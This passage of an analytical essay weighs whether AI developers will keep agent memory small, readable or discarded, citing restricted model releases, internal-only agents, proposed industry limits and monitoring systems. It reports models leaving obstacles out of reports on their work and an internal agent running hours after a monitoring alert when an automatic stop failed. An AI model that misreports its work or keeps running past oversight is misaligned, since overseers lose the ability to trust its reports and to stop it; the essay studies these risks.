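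GPT-6.2 may be a closer precedent, because its restrictions affect customers and have no end date. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the model's default limits on higher-risk cybersecurity requests. OpenAI admits that the change blocks some legitimate research and leaves the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It accepted that loss after its tests put the models above a threshold in its written safety framework. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited known browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor. The loss falls on the small share of customers who do security work, and Anthropic also restricts its public model in that field.

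That suggests a developer might be able to keep discarding context for agents that handle dangerous material or have access to the developer's own systems, and justify this by a measured threshold, while its ordinary assistant remembers. No company appears to have set such a threshold for memory. The GPT-6.2 restrictions are only weeks old, so they don't yet show that a company will accept the drawbacks for years.

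### Readable notes and changing weights

A developer that can't avoid memory altogether may still be able to keep it small and readable. Market pressure to go further looks weak now. The large assistants show users at least a summary of what they have stored, and Google's also records when each entry changed. Companies added these features to give users control over their data, but a reviewer could also use them to look for unwanted goals.

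OKdiario notes that OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT remembers. A software executive quoted by Kumari says that users often can't see deeper layers of memory, such as the numerical data that systems use to personalise replies. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer memory that nobody can read, because a customer can copy a list of facts into a rival's product but can't copy an adjustment to the model's weights.

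*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the fullest forecast of what companies will do. It focuses on the risk from agents whose updates are unreadable and unbounded, so they can drift any distance from the version the company tested. The post rates it "somewhat unlikely" that companies will release such agents to the general public, especially if agents that learn through text can do most office work. But it also predicts that developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, will release such agents once continual learning is widespread. If those agents turn out to be much more capable, companies that sell closed models would have a reason to follow.

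So far there is little sign of that gap. The nearest product comes from Trajectory, a company with 18 employees that Inc. Russia described in November 2026. Customers take an open model and connect Trajectory's software to their work applications, and the software retrains the model on feedback about the model's performance. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value companies. The founders say people keep control of the training, which they regard as much safer than unsupervised self-improvement.

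Investors valued Trajectory at $300 million, while OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, more than 4,000 times as much. Several competitors sell similar services, so there is a market, but it is for specialised models built for particular firms. When each firm trains its own version, a bad habit learned by one model wouldn't automatically spread to the others. The forecast would be in doubt if a general agent built this way began to beat the best closed models at ordinary office work, but no published comparison shows this.

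The other half of the forecast, that companies will keep the riskiest systems to themselves, fits what happened in 2026, though the reasons differ from the forecast's. Anthropic has limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Xataka compares the new staged release of models to drug trials and notes that limited access also protects a company's competitive advantage.

### Agents that no customer sees

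When a company keeps such agents for its own use, it has no customers for them, so most of the evidence about what buyers want is missing. The users are the company's own researchers, who notice at once if an agent forgets last week's experiments. They also have a stronger reason than most consumers to want memory, because rival laboratories are trying to finish the same research first.

Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, expects companies to give their internal agents more ways to retain information. His examples include access to context from a larger part of the company, memory stored in numerical form, and continual learning. Internal agents could also do the most harm with an unwanted goal, since they may work on the next model or on the systems that monitor them.

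TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger systems than they sell and struggle to control them. People inside the companies have discussed using the most advanced future models only internally, or not training new ones. Internal-only use would satisfy the public but leave the strongest agents, with the most memory, where outsiders can see least.

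Companies have shown some willingness to take on extra work to control their models. Before expanding internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models and can stop them. These measures are closer to what Mallen prefers than to discarding context, but they may not be enough. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within about a quarter of an hour, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours because people were unsure whether to end the experiment.

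Readable notes may be incomplete in this setting. OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work. An agent that omits obstacles from a report to its user may also omit them from a note to its successor, and a reviewer can only check what the note contains. Developers could discard context most easily in this case, because no customer would leave, but they seem less likely to do so here than in the other two cases.

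### Rules and agreements that could change the result

At the end of 2026, nothing stops a rival from offering memory, but of the claims in this argument, that is the one governments and companies could most easily make false. If every competitor had to forget, none would lose customers for doing so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's draft law would impose that requirement on teenagers' chatbots.

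Binding rules can force companies to accept larger losses than they would choose themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks to comply with US export controls. Five months later, the company was about to list its shares on Wall Street. But a general rule on AI memory looks unlikely in the United States, where President Trump said in September that the country is not going to be "putting on brakes".

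Voluntary agreements are further along. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as self-regulation that Trump called "morally binding" but that has no legal force. Apple and Microsoft, which both sell assistants, did not sign.

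In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and that lower values mean better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki did not propose an initial limit or a date.

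Pachocki states his thresholds as log-perplexity, the model's average surprise per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises the problem that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 70 units on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average is 0.70. If the other splits it into 130, its average is 0.54, so it seems much closer to the limit even though it predicts the text no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring surprise per word, and the proposal also allows measurements other than perplexity.

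Such a limit wouldn't restrict memory, because an agent with a notebook runs on the same model as one without. But companies could make the same kind of agreement about memory. They might agree, for example, that no agent will share unreadable memory with other agents until auditors have a tested way to inspect it. The signatories would give up little now, since their consumer products don't seem to depend on unreadable memory, and the agreement would stop any of them from sharing it first.

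Rivals also have to be able to check that an agreement is being kept. Anyone can test whether a consumer assistant remembers a made-up fact from last week. Finding out whether the assistant's memory is readable requires access to the company's systems, and outsiders cannot learn how much the company's internal agents retain. An agreement to discard context would therefore be easiest to enforce for chatbots, where it would do the least for safety. Enforcing it for internal agents would require auditors who work inside the companies and can read the memory stores.

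Developers could take a smaller step, without needing rivals to agree, in the risk reports they write on the dangers of new models. Anthropic's Mythos report was the only one in Mallen's survey that covered misalignment spreading after release, and even it left the subject out of its overall assessment of risk. Mallen wants the overall assessment to cover whether an agent's motivations stay stable throughout its use. A developer that discards context could then answer that question more easily than a competitor whose agents remember everything, and so would gain something in return for making its agents less useful.
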